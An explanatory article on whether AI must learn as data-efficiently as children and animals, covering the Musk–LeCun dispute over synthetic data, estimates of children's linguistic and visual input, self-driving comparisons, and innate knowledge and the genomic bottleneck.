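# Data-efficient learning and human-level AI: the debate over synthetic data and animal-like learning

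## The dispute and the basic terms

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, given what it already knows. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, look inefficient by this measure because they train on trillions of words, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. Since about 2023, researchers and company heads have argued over whether the difference matters. Some expect developers to keep training models on ever more data, using machine-generated (synthetic) data once human writing runs short. Others think that models need so much data because their learning methods are poor, and that AI will reach human level only when machines learn more like children and animals.

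Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of synthetic data. He runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Yann LeCun, the best-known critic, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company.

### What Musk and LeCun have said

In an interview streamed on X on 8 January 2025, Musk said that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", and that this had happened "basically last year". Most estimates were later. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) contrasts his date with a projection of 2028 to 2032 by the research group Epoch AI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar claim a month before Musk, telling the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that "we have achieved peak data and there'll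 be no more". *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (PetaPixel, 2025) quotes both remarks.

Musk's remedy was synthetic data, which he called the only way to supplement what people have written. Nairametrics (2025) quoted him as saying that a model would write an essay or come up with a thesis, grade its own work, and teach itself that way. He acknowledged that the grading is a problem, asking "how do you know the answer is hallucinated or real?" (A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a model.) If the same model writes and grades the essay, it will give good marks to any false claims it has learned. Some researchers also warn of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

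LeCun's objection is older than the interview. People who follow the quarrel usually trace it to a November 2023 exchange on X between LeCun, Musk and the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan, in which LeCun called more data a temporary stopgap. He has made the underlying case many times since. At a Meta event described in Griffin's *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*, LeCun said that machines "don't stack up" against animals, which learn quickly and find out what works, and that he did not have especially clever animals in mind. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying, "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence."

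His favourite example is driving. In remarks quoted by the bioethics news site Genethique, he said that a person learns to drive in about twenty hours, whereas a car trained with existing techniques would need hundreds or thousands of hours and would cause thousands of accidents. Developers can train the car in a simulator, but in his view simulation "is never really perfect". He attributes the human advantage to a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. With such a model, a driver can predict what would happen if the car hit a tree without having to hit one.

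In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. But he rejects the belief, which he attributes to a lot of people in AI, that the field already has the right paradigm and only needs to scale it up. He thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing. In his most recent statement, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on 30 November 2026 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he said more bluntly that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because the systems have to understand the real world.

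Musk's position has changed more. In June 2025 he announced that Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", after which xAI would retrain the model on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage", as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. This is the largest use of synthetic data anyone has proposed, and it raises the same question he had raised in January. Grok can delete errors only if it can identify them, and it was trained on the corpus that contains them.

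On 28 July 2026, Musk posted on X, "Where we are going there is no training data." Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories, takes this to mean models that write and criticise their own material (*Elon Musk*, 2026), but this is its own guess. The post could equally refer to robots learning by practice, or to nothing definite.

Musk's spending since then is hard to reconcile with the view that synthetic data is the only thing left. In August, Hong (2026) reported in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* that Grok was training on SpaceX's company data and that Musk had told employees they would be its "parents". In October, Musk explained why SpaceX had bought the code editor Cursor for about $60 billion. According to 新智元's *马斯克亲口承认：全球只有3家拥有足够数据，自己不在其中*, he said that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor had collected enough programming data to build a serious superintelligence, and that Google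 perhaps half qualified. Cursor's data come from working programmers, who accept the editor's suggestions, delete them, or fix a few lines. Musk also wanted the company's sales force, so the price doesn't show exactly how much the data are worth to him.

Tesla lacks training data for its humanoid robot, Optimus, so Musk told investors later that month that the company would have to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and let them practise. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him comparing the robots to children, who start out wobbly and learn "by playing". LeCun could have said the same about children, though a toddler learns with one body rather than thousands.

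### Tokens, training and synthetic data

A token is the unit of text a language model reads, roughly three quarters of an English word. A long word may take several: a model might read "unhelpful" as "un", "help" and "ful". LeCun puts the training data of a typical large model at about 20 trillion tokens, which makes some 15 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 100,000 years to get through them. (IT之家 speaks of several thousand years, which is much too low.)

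Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of general data. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that "Paris" gets a slightly higher probability next time. Repeating this over trillions of tokens teaches the model grammar, facts and much of the structure behind them. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun admits he was surprised by how well such a simple form of prediction works for text. He had spent years trying the same thing with video, where it is much harder because the possible next frames, unlike the possible next words, are too numerous to list.

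Reinforcement learning is training by trial, in which attempts that earn reward become more likely. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list. It produces many attempts, a set of tests checks each one, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. The tests are a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is right. It is hard to work out which steps deserve credit for a result. In chess, as LeCun explains, you play a whole game before you learn whether a given move was good, and the result must then be used to judge the individual moves. Where no verifier exists, people can rate the model's outputs instead, which costs far more per answer.

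A verifier can also be wrong. According to 新智元, Musk described reading the training records of a new version of Grok and finding faulty problems that led the grader to reject correct answers. The model then tried one answer after another more or less at random. 新智元 also reports that Musk considers programming a special case because software is deterministic, so running the tests settles whether the code works.

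In-context learning is adapting to a new task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. A user can invent a small language, type in a dozen words and two rules of grammar, and ask for a translation of a new sentence. A good model will often get it right, but nothing it learned about the language carries over to a new conversation. This makes data efficiency hard to define, because one could count only the examples in the prompt or also the 20 trillion tokens the model was trained on. The same question arises for the student driver, who has twenty hours of lessons and also many years of watching things move.

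Synthetic data is training data produced by a model or a simulator rather than recorded from people or the world. For example, a model might rewrite an encyclopedia article on tides as a conversation between a teacher and a pupil, and the developer would train on both versions. Rogelberg notes that Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, on 100 million generated examples. A developer can also train on the answers of somebody else's model, and Musk has reportedly testified that xAI did this with OpenAI's.

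The source of such data's correctness matters a great deal. The conversation about tides is as accurate as the article, provided the model copied the facts properly. A generated proof is right if a proof checker accepts it. Musk's self-graded essay is checked only by the model's own judgement. The recordings from the Optimus robots would not be synthetic by the definition used here, because they record real hands dropping real objects, even though the robots do the practising after watching people perform the tasks. Arguments about whether "synthetic data works" tend to go wrong because the two sides have different cases in mind.

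### Three claims that people run together

When LeCun says that animals learn faster than machines and that more data is therefore a stopgap, he is making more than one claim:

1. Humans and animals learn from less data than current AI systems do. (Call this the gap.)
2. AI cannot reach human level without learning about as data-efficiently as humans or animals. This is the requirement claim.
3. Using ever more data, synthetic or real, only compensates for learning methods that will be replaced. This is the stopgap claim.

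You can accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two, though it's easy to go from accepting the first to accepting the last.

Someone can accept that humans learn from less data than machines do without thinking that the difference matters much. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, played far more games of chess against itself than a grandmaster could play in a lifetime, and became much stronger than any grandmaster. A person might expect the same to happen in programming or biology. If machines can produce the data cheaply enough, they don't need to learn from as little of it as humans do, and the inefficient method need not be temporary.

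Someone might accept only the requirement claim. They think a human-level AI would have to learn an unfamiliar job about as fast as a new employee does, but that the best models already do this through in-context learning. They compare pretraining to everything the employee learned before the first day. On this view, no gap remains in the sense that matters, so the extra data isn't masking a defect.

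The stopgap claim is a forecast about technology, and engineers replace methods for many reasons, above all cost. Someone could expect somebody to find a cheaper way to train models within ten years while also believing that present methods would reach human level if developers kept paying for them, and that comparing a language model with a child is meaningless.

Even if the gap exists and the requirement claim is true, it doesn't follow that the data is a stopgap. Pretraining on an enormous body of data might be how one builds a quick learner, as a permanent substitute for whatever evolution gave the child. LeCun suggests something similar for sciences where data are scarce. He hopes to pretrain a generic model on lots of data from different sources and then adapt it with the little data a particular experiment provides, so he doesn't object to using large amounts of data as such.

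LeCun's example of a person learning to drive in twenty hours supports the claim that humans learn from less data than AI systems do. But he also calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. By that measure, the child has not learned from less data. The calculation instead supports the claim that text is the wrong kind of data, or at least not enough by itself. Someone could accept that claim and conclude that AI needs a very large amount of video.

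The requirement claim also depends on what "human level" means. LeCun uses the phrase for systems that have all the capabilities of humans and perhaps exceed them in some domains. Learning to drive in twenty hours is a human capability, so the requirement claim is automatically true if we read his definition strictly. The claim is interesting only if "human level" means something like being able to do the work that people do, however the system learned to do it.

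### The main camps

The synthetic-data camp expects generated data to take pretraining beyond what human writing alone allows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that developers should be all right once they pass the "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which a model is good enough to create good training data. *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 paper on generating text for pretraining, observes that adding more data eventually hits a "data wall" and presents a method for producing better synthetic text to get past it.

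A related camp would rather have models learn by practising tasks than by writing their own training data. It favours tasks where success can be checked with a test suite, a proof checker or results in the physical world. Judging by his remarks on code and on Optimus, Musk belongs at least partly to this camp.

LeCun's camp wants new learning methods. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), his company, AMI, is building world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does, and has a reported $1 billion in initial funding. Sutskever is harder to assign to a camp. Like Musk, he thought the data had run out, but he predicted that the shortage would force developers to change how they build models.

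A last group thinks the gap is mostly an artefact of the comparison. They say people compare a model that starts from random parameters with a child who starts with an inherited brain, and count every word the model reads while ignoring most of what the child sees and hears. They would instead compare a pretrained model with an adult on a task new to both, and they expect much of the difference to disappear.

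## What data efficiency means and how much data a child receives

Whether the gap is real or an artefact of the comparison depends on how we measure data efficiency. Any figure is undefined without a stated task, unit of data, and prior (whatever the learner brings to the task before seeing its data). People who quote such figures usually leave out at least one of these.

### Prior, task and unit

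Suppose a learner has to work out which of a million equally likely rules is generating examples, and each example eliminates half of the remaining rules. The learner will need about 20 examples, because 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. A learner who already knows that the answer is one of eight rules needs only three. The second learner needs fewer examples because it starts with fewer possibilities, not because it uses each example better.

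People depend on their priors just as heavily. A LessWrong essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who had people play a simple video game with ladders and platforms, and redrew it so that things no longer looked like what they were. Players finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid the main visual cues to what was an object and what it was for, players took more than twenty minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves.

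A comparison of data efficiency has to specify a level of performance, which the usual comparison of corpus sizes leaves out. Developers train a model on 20 trillion tokens because they have the tokens and the model keeps improving, and the result can draft a contract in Portuguese, which no four-year-old can do. The amount of data a developer used is therefore only an upper limit on what a model needs to talk like a four-year-old. Researchers also test models and children differently. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the cognitive scientist Michael Frank (2023) points out that models often get complex reasoning problems while children get simple tasks with plenty of help.

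Researchers can count data in words, bytes, hours or games, but it isn't always obvious which events to count. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which played about 40 million games against itself. Suppose it had needed only a hundred games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and could have simulated the rest internally. An engineer who is short of real games would care about the hundred. Byrnes would still use the 40 million when comparing AlphaZero with people, because a person who plays chess in their head takes in little else at the time, so imagined practice takes time away from other experience.

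The engineer in this example uses more compute so as to need less data. Data efficiency is different from compute efficiency, which is how little calculation a learner needs to reach a given performance. A student who reads a textbook ten times uses the same data as one who reads it once, but does ten times the work. According to the LessWrong essay, text has been plentiful, and developers have usually found it cheaper to add new text than to learn more from the text they already had. The large amount of data that machines use is therefore partly a result of prices.

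Data efficiency also differs from generalisation, which is how well a learner copes with situations unlike those in its data. A child can memorise the multiplication table from a hundred examples and still be unable to multiply 27 by 34.

The prior matters most for in-context learning. Suppose a user tells a model that "dog^3" means "three dogs" and asks what "cat^5" means. A good model will answer "five cats". The pretrained model needs only one example to do this, but it would never have succeeded without pretraining on trillions of tokens. The example is ambiguous, since "dog^3" could also mean the third dog or a dog with three legs. Both the model and a human reader pick the sensible reading because they have learned how people use notation.

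So the pretrained model passes the test if the task is to answer immediately, and it is then about as data-efficient as a person. But a person who learns the notation will probably remember it next week, whereas the model loses it when the conversation ends, so one example in the prompt doesn't give the model a lasting habit.

### Counting words

Most people who cite the gap measure it in words. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, starts from the figure that a person hears or reads an average of 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 12 million words a year and about 200 million by adulthood.

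Frank estimates that a child whose family talks a lot hears around a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and about 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week could bring the total at age 20 to 400 million. Where adults say little to children, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or about 6 million by age 5.

The LessWrong essay reports that, among open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, or 75,000 times as many as an adult has encountered, and 40 trillion tokens bring the ratio to 150,000. A reasonable round figure is 100,000. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the ratio at close to a million, but that requires a model trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, the top of the range it gives.

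The contrast looks even larger for toddlers. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Frank's estimate that children start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words. Much of that speech is hard to learn from. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of language learning*, Frank says the million words a month include everything spoken around the baby, such as parents discussing a credit card bill. The useful part is more often short, repetitive talk about a toy the child is holding.

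As noted above, these ratios are flawed because they compare what developers used with what children needed. They also grow whenever developers collect more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens in 2020. Llama 4 Scout's corpus is 80 times as large, while children hear no more than they did in 2020. Frank's 2023 estimate of the gap was three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) allows for as many as six, but this increase doesn't imply that models became worse at learning.

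A better comparison is between learners that have received the same number of words. Wilkins reports that Frank made this comparison informally, telling MIT Technology Review that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words. This is evidence of a gap in language learning, but GPT-2 is an old model that began with random parameters and received only text, while the child also had two years of visual experience.

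### Counting what comes in through the eyes

LeCun has estimated how much visual data a child receives, and his estimate has changed. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) counted 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, or 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and so by this count has received about 10^15 bytes, more than 1,000 terabytes. A language model's 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, came to 20 terabytes. He concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model and had passed the model's total after 300 waking hours.

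In the calculation that IT之家 reported in November 2026, LeCun uses a rate of 2 megabytes a second, and the child's total falls to about 100 terabytes (10^14 bytes). He now counts 20 to 30 trillion tokens of training text for a language model, at 3 bytes each, which he also rounds to 100 terabytes. The two totals are therefore about equal, whereas the child's was previously fifty times larger.

The lower rate is the better estimate. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Each cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average, depending on its type, and the retina's roughly 100,000 ganglion cells together sent about 875,000. A human eye has about ten times as many of these cells, so at the same rate it would send some 9 million bits, or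 1.1 megabytes, a second, and two eyes would send a little over 2 megabytes. LeCun's 2024 slide gives 10 bytes a second per fibre, but the measurements give about 10 bits, so he seems to have mixed up the two units. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes on a podcast in which he used the 20-megabyte figure, includes an earlier check of that figure that also arrived at 2.

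Even 2 megabytes a second is probably too high. Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent, but neighbouring cells send partly the same information, and the two eyes see much the same scene. The LessWrong essay allows for the overlap by multiplying one eye's output by 1.2 instead of 2, which gives 1.5 megabytes a second and about 86 terabytes by age four. Its total by age 12 is 300 terabytes, about four times the storage size of a 40-trillion-token corpus. The text should also be measured by its information content, because the retinal figure already is. At an estimated 4 bits or so per token, the ratio rises to fifteen.

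The data rate drops sharply further into the brain. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, reports that a million bits a second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. At that lower rate, a four-year-old has received 72 gigabytes, roughly a thousandth of the text corpus.

The lowest estimate comes from behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calculates how much information people handle in measurable tasks. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspects it for 5.5 seconds first. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. Other tasks range from 5 bits a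 second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough figure. At 10 bits a second, someone who absorbed information day and night for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

| What one counts | Rate | Total in 16,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 20 megabytes a second | 1,150 terabytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun in 2026 (IT之家) | 2 megabytes a second | 115 terabytes |
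| Rate from Koch and colleagues, adjusted for overlap between the eyes | 1.5 megabytes a second | 86 terabytes |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 bits a second | 72 gigabytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits a second | 72 megabytes |
| For comparison: 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text | | 60 to 90 terabytes |

A four-year-old has received either over ten times as much data as a language model or a millionth as much, depending on where one measures it along the path from eye to action.

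One objection to the 10-bit figure is that people learn a lot without noticing. In reply, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which partly rewired the kittens' visual cortex. But narrowing the range of angles an animal expects from 180 degrees to 40 takes only about 2 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 180/40), so even complete adaptation would have taught the kittens very little. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing.

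Another problem with using the 10-bit figure to judge data efficiency is that a learner can need much more data than the information it ends up with. Whether a coin lands heads 51 or 49 percent of the time is a one-bit question, but you would have to toss the coin about 10,000 times to be fairly sure of the answer. The kittens may have needed many thousands of glances to acquire their 2 bits. A language model also ends up smaller than its corpus, with parameters that fill a few terabytes. Zheng and Meister's figure gives some idea of how much people retain and use, but not of how much they had to see.

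### Little data or a great deal?

In his Harvard slides, LeCun argues against language models using two examples: a person who learns to drive in 20 hours, and a four-year-old who has taken in terabytes of data. The driving example makes people seem to need little data, while the four-year-old example suggests they use a lot.

The best way to reconcile the two is to separate the total data a child receives from the data it needs for each new skill. On this account, a child uses an enormous amount of sensory data to learn how objects, people and animals behave, and needs little data for most of what it learns later because it can build on that knowledge. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says that babies in their first months can do little except observe, and learn a great deal that way. A child who hears the word "zebra" can already tell animals from furniture and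 stripes from spots, so the child only has to connect the word to something familiar. The 10 to 30 million words are then a poor measure of the data needed to learn a language, because the child had learned much of what the words refer to without them.

But a pretrained language model also fits this description. Once LeCun's two claims are reconciled this way, the raw data totals no longer show that people are more efficient than models. This leaves a narrower claim, that models still need far more data than an educated person for each lasting skill they add after pretraining.

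*The data black hole at the center of AI* makes this case with the market for expert data. Developers hire hundreds of specialists per skill to write worked examples and grading criteria, even for jobs such as polishing a Word document. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is stronger evidence than the word count because both the model and the person already have a general education. However, it measures how much data developers buy, and a company with millions of customers will keep buying examples long after its model reaches the level of a passable beginner.

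Bytes are also an odd way to measure learning. At LeCun's flat rate of 2 megabytes a second, a child who stares at a wall for one minute receives 120 megabytes, the same amount as 30 million words of text, which is every word the child hears before it can speak in sentences. Fridman raised a version of this objection in the interview, saying that language is already compressed and carries more information per byte than video. LeCun answered that most knowledge of the physical world is never put into language. He may be right, but then his argument depends on what the data are about, and the number of terabytes adds little to it.

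### Blindness and deafness

People born blind are not at a severe disadvantage in general intelligence, which suggests that the sheer volume of visual data doesn't matter much. According to Byrnes, people blind from birth, and even those who can neither see nor hear, are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. He thinks vision supplies more than 99 percent of the sensory data going to the brain, though he says he didn't double-check this and that the calculation is controversial. On his percentage, a blind four-year-old has received about 1 terabyte of data, compared with 115 terabytes for a sighted child and 60 to 90 for a language model.

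*The data black hole at the center of AI* extends the argument to deaf people who communicate by signing and reading and supposedly take in far fewer than 200 million words. This part is weaker because the essay gives no count, and a deaf child with signing parents sees language all day. The low end of Frank's range supports the argument better, because children who hear a tenth as much speech as others can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

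LeCun told Fridman that touch has about the same bandwidth as vision, and hearing a little less. If he is right, a blind child would still receive well over half of the usual sensory data, and a deafblind child about a third, which would answer the argument from blindness. These figures contradict Byrnes's 99 percent, but neither LeCun nor Byrnes cites a measurement of touch.

A more convincing reply relies on interaction instead of the number of bytes. A blind child handles cups, drops them, bumps into doors and gets answers from its parents, so it has the contact with a responsive world that LeCun says text lacks. He told Fridman that this world could even be simulated. The example of blind children is therefore strong evidence that intelligence doesn't need terabytes of video, but it gives little reason to doubt that intelligence needs some experience of acting on things.

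Blind people also learn about colours, lightning and the horizon from what others tell them, which suggests that words can convey more about the visible world than LeCun allows. Someone could reply that blind people still inherit brains that evolved in sighted ancestors, which may help them to some extent.

Deafblindness would be the most telling case, but Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. At a million words a month, she might have heard almost 20 million words by then.

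Byrnes adds that a fair table would count the images and video used to train current models, as well as the text. Including them would raise the models' total by an amount nobody outside the companies knows, and would make the blind child look even more efficient by comparison.

### Twenty hours at the wheel

Driving is a harder case, because it does depend on sight and a teenager has spent years watching traffic. Counting only the lessons, a teenager who drives for 20 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, about 330,000 times as far as the teenager. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software, about 17 million times as far.

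At 16 waking hours a day, the teenager has been awake for about 100,000 hours by age 17. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took some 330 million hours, or 3,300 times as long. Waymo's road miles took under 7 million hours, or only about 67 times as long. *The data black hole at the center of AI* claims a difference of at least three to four orders of magnitude for both companies, even with earlier life included. That holds for Tesla, but it holds for Waymo only if the billions of miles it has driven in simulation are included. Counting every waking hour also understates the gap in road experience, since the teenager spent most of those hours away from roads.

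The comparison has other weaknesses. Fleet mileage counts all the miles the cars have driven, and there is no evidence that the companies needed all of them for training. Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, so they must meet a higher standard than a teenager who can drive passably after 20 hours but is still a dangerous novice. Larger models also generally need less data to reach the same performance, and the computer in the car is small. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, whereas the brain has around 150 trillion synapses. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is a crude assumption, the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger.

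Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's training data is unfair, because the teenager also has life experience. But he argues that giving a machine that experience wouldn't help, because no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive like a person from the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice with minimal instruction. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He also rejects the suggestion that such an algorithm exists but is too large for a car's computer or too expensive to run.

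Nobody has done it, which is fair evidence given how much money there is in self-driving cars. It is weaker evidence about what present methods could do if someone tried, because a company that wants cars on the road soon has little reason to train a driving system on experience like a child's, starting from infancy.

The LessWrong essay agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training world models that carry over to new tasks, but argues that the remaining gap is smaller. It gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that plans with a learned world model, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. This larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer. Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, much less than the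 teenager's 100,000 waking hours but almost 900 times as long as the lessons.

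## What humans and animals inherit before they learn

All these totals start at birth, which many people think is too late. They argue that animals become competent after very little experience because evolution did much of the learning over hundreds of millions of years and passed on the results in the genome. They therefore consider it unfair to compare a newborn's brain, which evolution has in effect pretrained, with a network that starts from random parameters. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador's column in The Transmitter, *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, uses this argument to explain why a toddler needs so much less language than GPT-4 did.

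The argument's success depends largely on whether "the results" are knowledge or a better way of acquiring it.

### Animals that barely need to learn

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt walks within hours of birth, a newborn spider is ready to hunt, and a squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months. He doubts that even the cleverest learning algorithm could produce these abilities from so little experience. He also cites closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, which rules out teaching by parents as the explanation.

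Depth perception is another example. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes the "visual cliff", a platform with a sheet of glass on either side, built by the psychologist Eleanor Gibson. One side has a surface just below the glass, and the other has a surface far below it. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they were in the light. Cats raised in the dark walked onto both sides at first, but began to avoid the deep side after a few days, as their vision improved. The cats can't have learned this from experience on the cliff, because the glass had held them up every time.

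These examples support the claim that animals start with a great deal, which undermines the claim that they learn fast. A colt that walks on its first afternoon has hardly learned to walk. Some of what LeCun admires when he says that machines can't match a cat or a rat may therefore have nothing to do with data-efficient learning, though some of it clearly does. Zador points out that an animal that eats fruit might inherit a tendency to look for trees but still has to learn where the local groves are. Humans also have an unusually long childhood, so a colt is weak evidence about how a person learns to drive.

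Learning may begin before birth, too. Spelke cites recordings from fetal mice in which the retina, before it has seen anything, produces patterns of activity like those caused by moving through a scene. She suggests that this activity might create or sharpen the innate ability to perceive depth. If so, the genome could contain instructions for generating practice data instead of the finished ability, and that data would be a biological version of synthetic data.

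### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, both in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and in an interview cited later. That is the size of a text file that uses one byte per letter of the sequence, and it overstates the information by a factor of four.

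Only part of the genome's 750 megabytes concerns the brain, and nobody has a good figure for how much. Between 1 and 2 percent of the genome, or roughly 7 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins, though some of the rest controls when and where genes are active. Many genes, including a lot that people share with yeast, do jobs that any cell needs, such as producing energy.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10^14 in all. Specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10^11), so a complete list of connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is some 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even if every synapse were already in the right place and the genome only had to record whether it was strong or weak, that would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

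The genome of the small worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 90,000 entries, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million bits. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it can only contain rules for building the brain. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. A learning rule is also compact, because the same rule can apply to trillions of synapses. So is a reward signal such as "sweet things are good".

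Patel concludes that evolution can't have pretrained the brain the way a developer pretrains a model, since a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He is right, and correcting his figure strengthens his case. But a small inheritance can still save a lot of data. In the earlier example, a coin lands heads either 51 or 49 percent of the time. An animal that inherits the answer receives one bit and avoids about 10,000 tosses. Six billion well-chosen bits could replace a huge amount of experience, provided they concern things that stay the same from one generation to the next.

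### Inherited knowledge

Spelke argues that babies are born with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The system for objects represents them as solid things that move continuously and still exist when out of sight. The system for agents represents them as pursuing goals efficiently. Children then use these systems to learn language and more advanced concepts, including new concepts of number.

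Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things, because they look longer when something changes in a way that matters to them. In one experiment, four-month-olds saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers removed the block to show either one whole rod or two short pieces. If the rod had been still, the babies looked equally long at both, so they apparently had no expectation about what was behind the block. If the two visible ends had moved back and forth together, the babies looked longer at the two pieces, as though they had previously seen one connected object.

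But a four-month-old has had plenty of time to learn. At LeCun's rate of 2 megabytes a second, a baby who is awake for ten hours a day has received more than 8 terabytes by that age. Studies of newborns are better evidence of inheritance. Newborns perceive the hidden rod as whole, but only when it moves in rapid jumps. Newly hatched chicks show similar abilities. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and doesn't explain how it develops in the individual. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but for data efficiency, how an ability develops matters less than whether the animal needed outside data to acquire it.

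Zador thinks inherited structure and learning usually work together. Rat pups begin to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but they learn the content of each map. He calls the limited capacity of the genome the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests it may be an advantage. Because the genome can't encode every detail of a successful brain, it has to encode general rules, which are more likely to be useful in new situations.

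Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every neuron in a network a binary label, then trained a second, much smaller network to predict the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The small network represents the genome. They alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small one to reproduce the large one's connections, and each time they rebuilt the large network from the small one's output.

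A network rebuilt from a "genome" 322 times smaller than itself recognised 94 percent of handwritten digits before any further training. An ordinary network starts at chance, 10 percent, and reaches 98 percent when fully trained. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a network rebuilt after 92-fold compression started at 76 percent, compared with 89 percent after full training. A small description can therefore pass on a good deal of skill, at least for simple tasks and with far milder compression than the brain would need.

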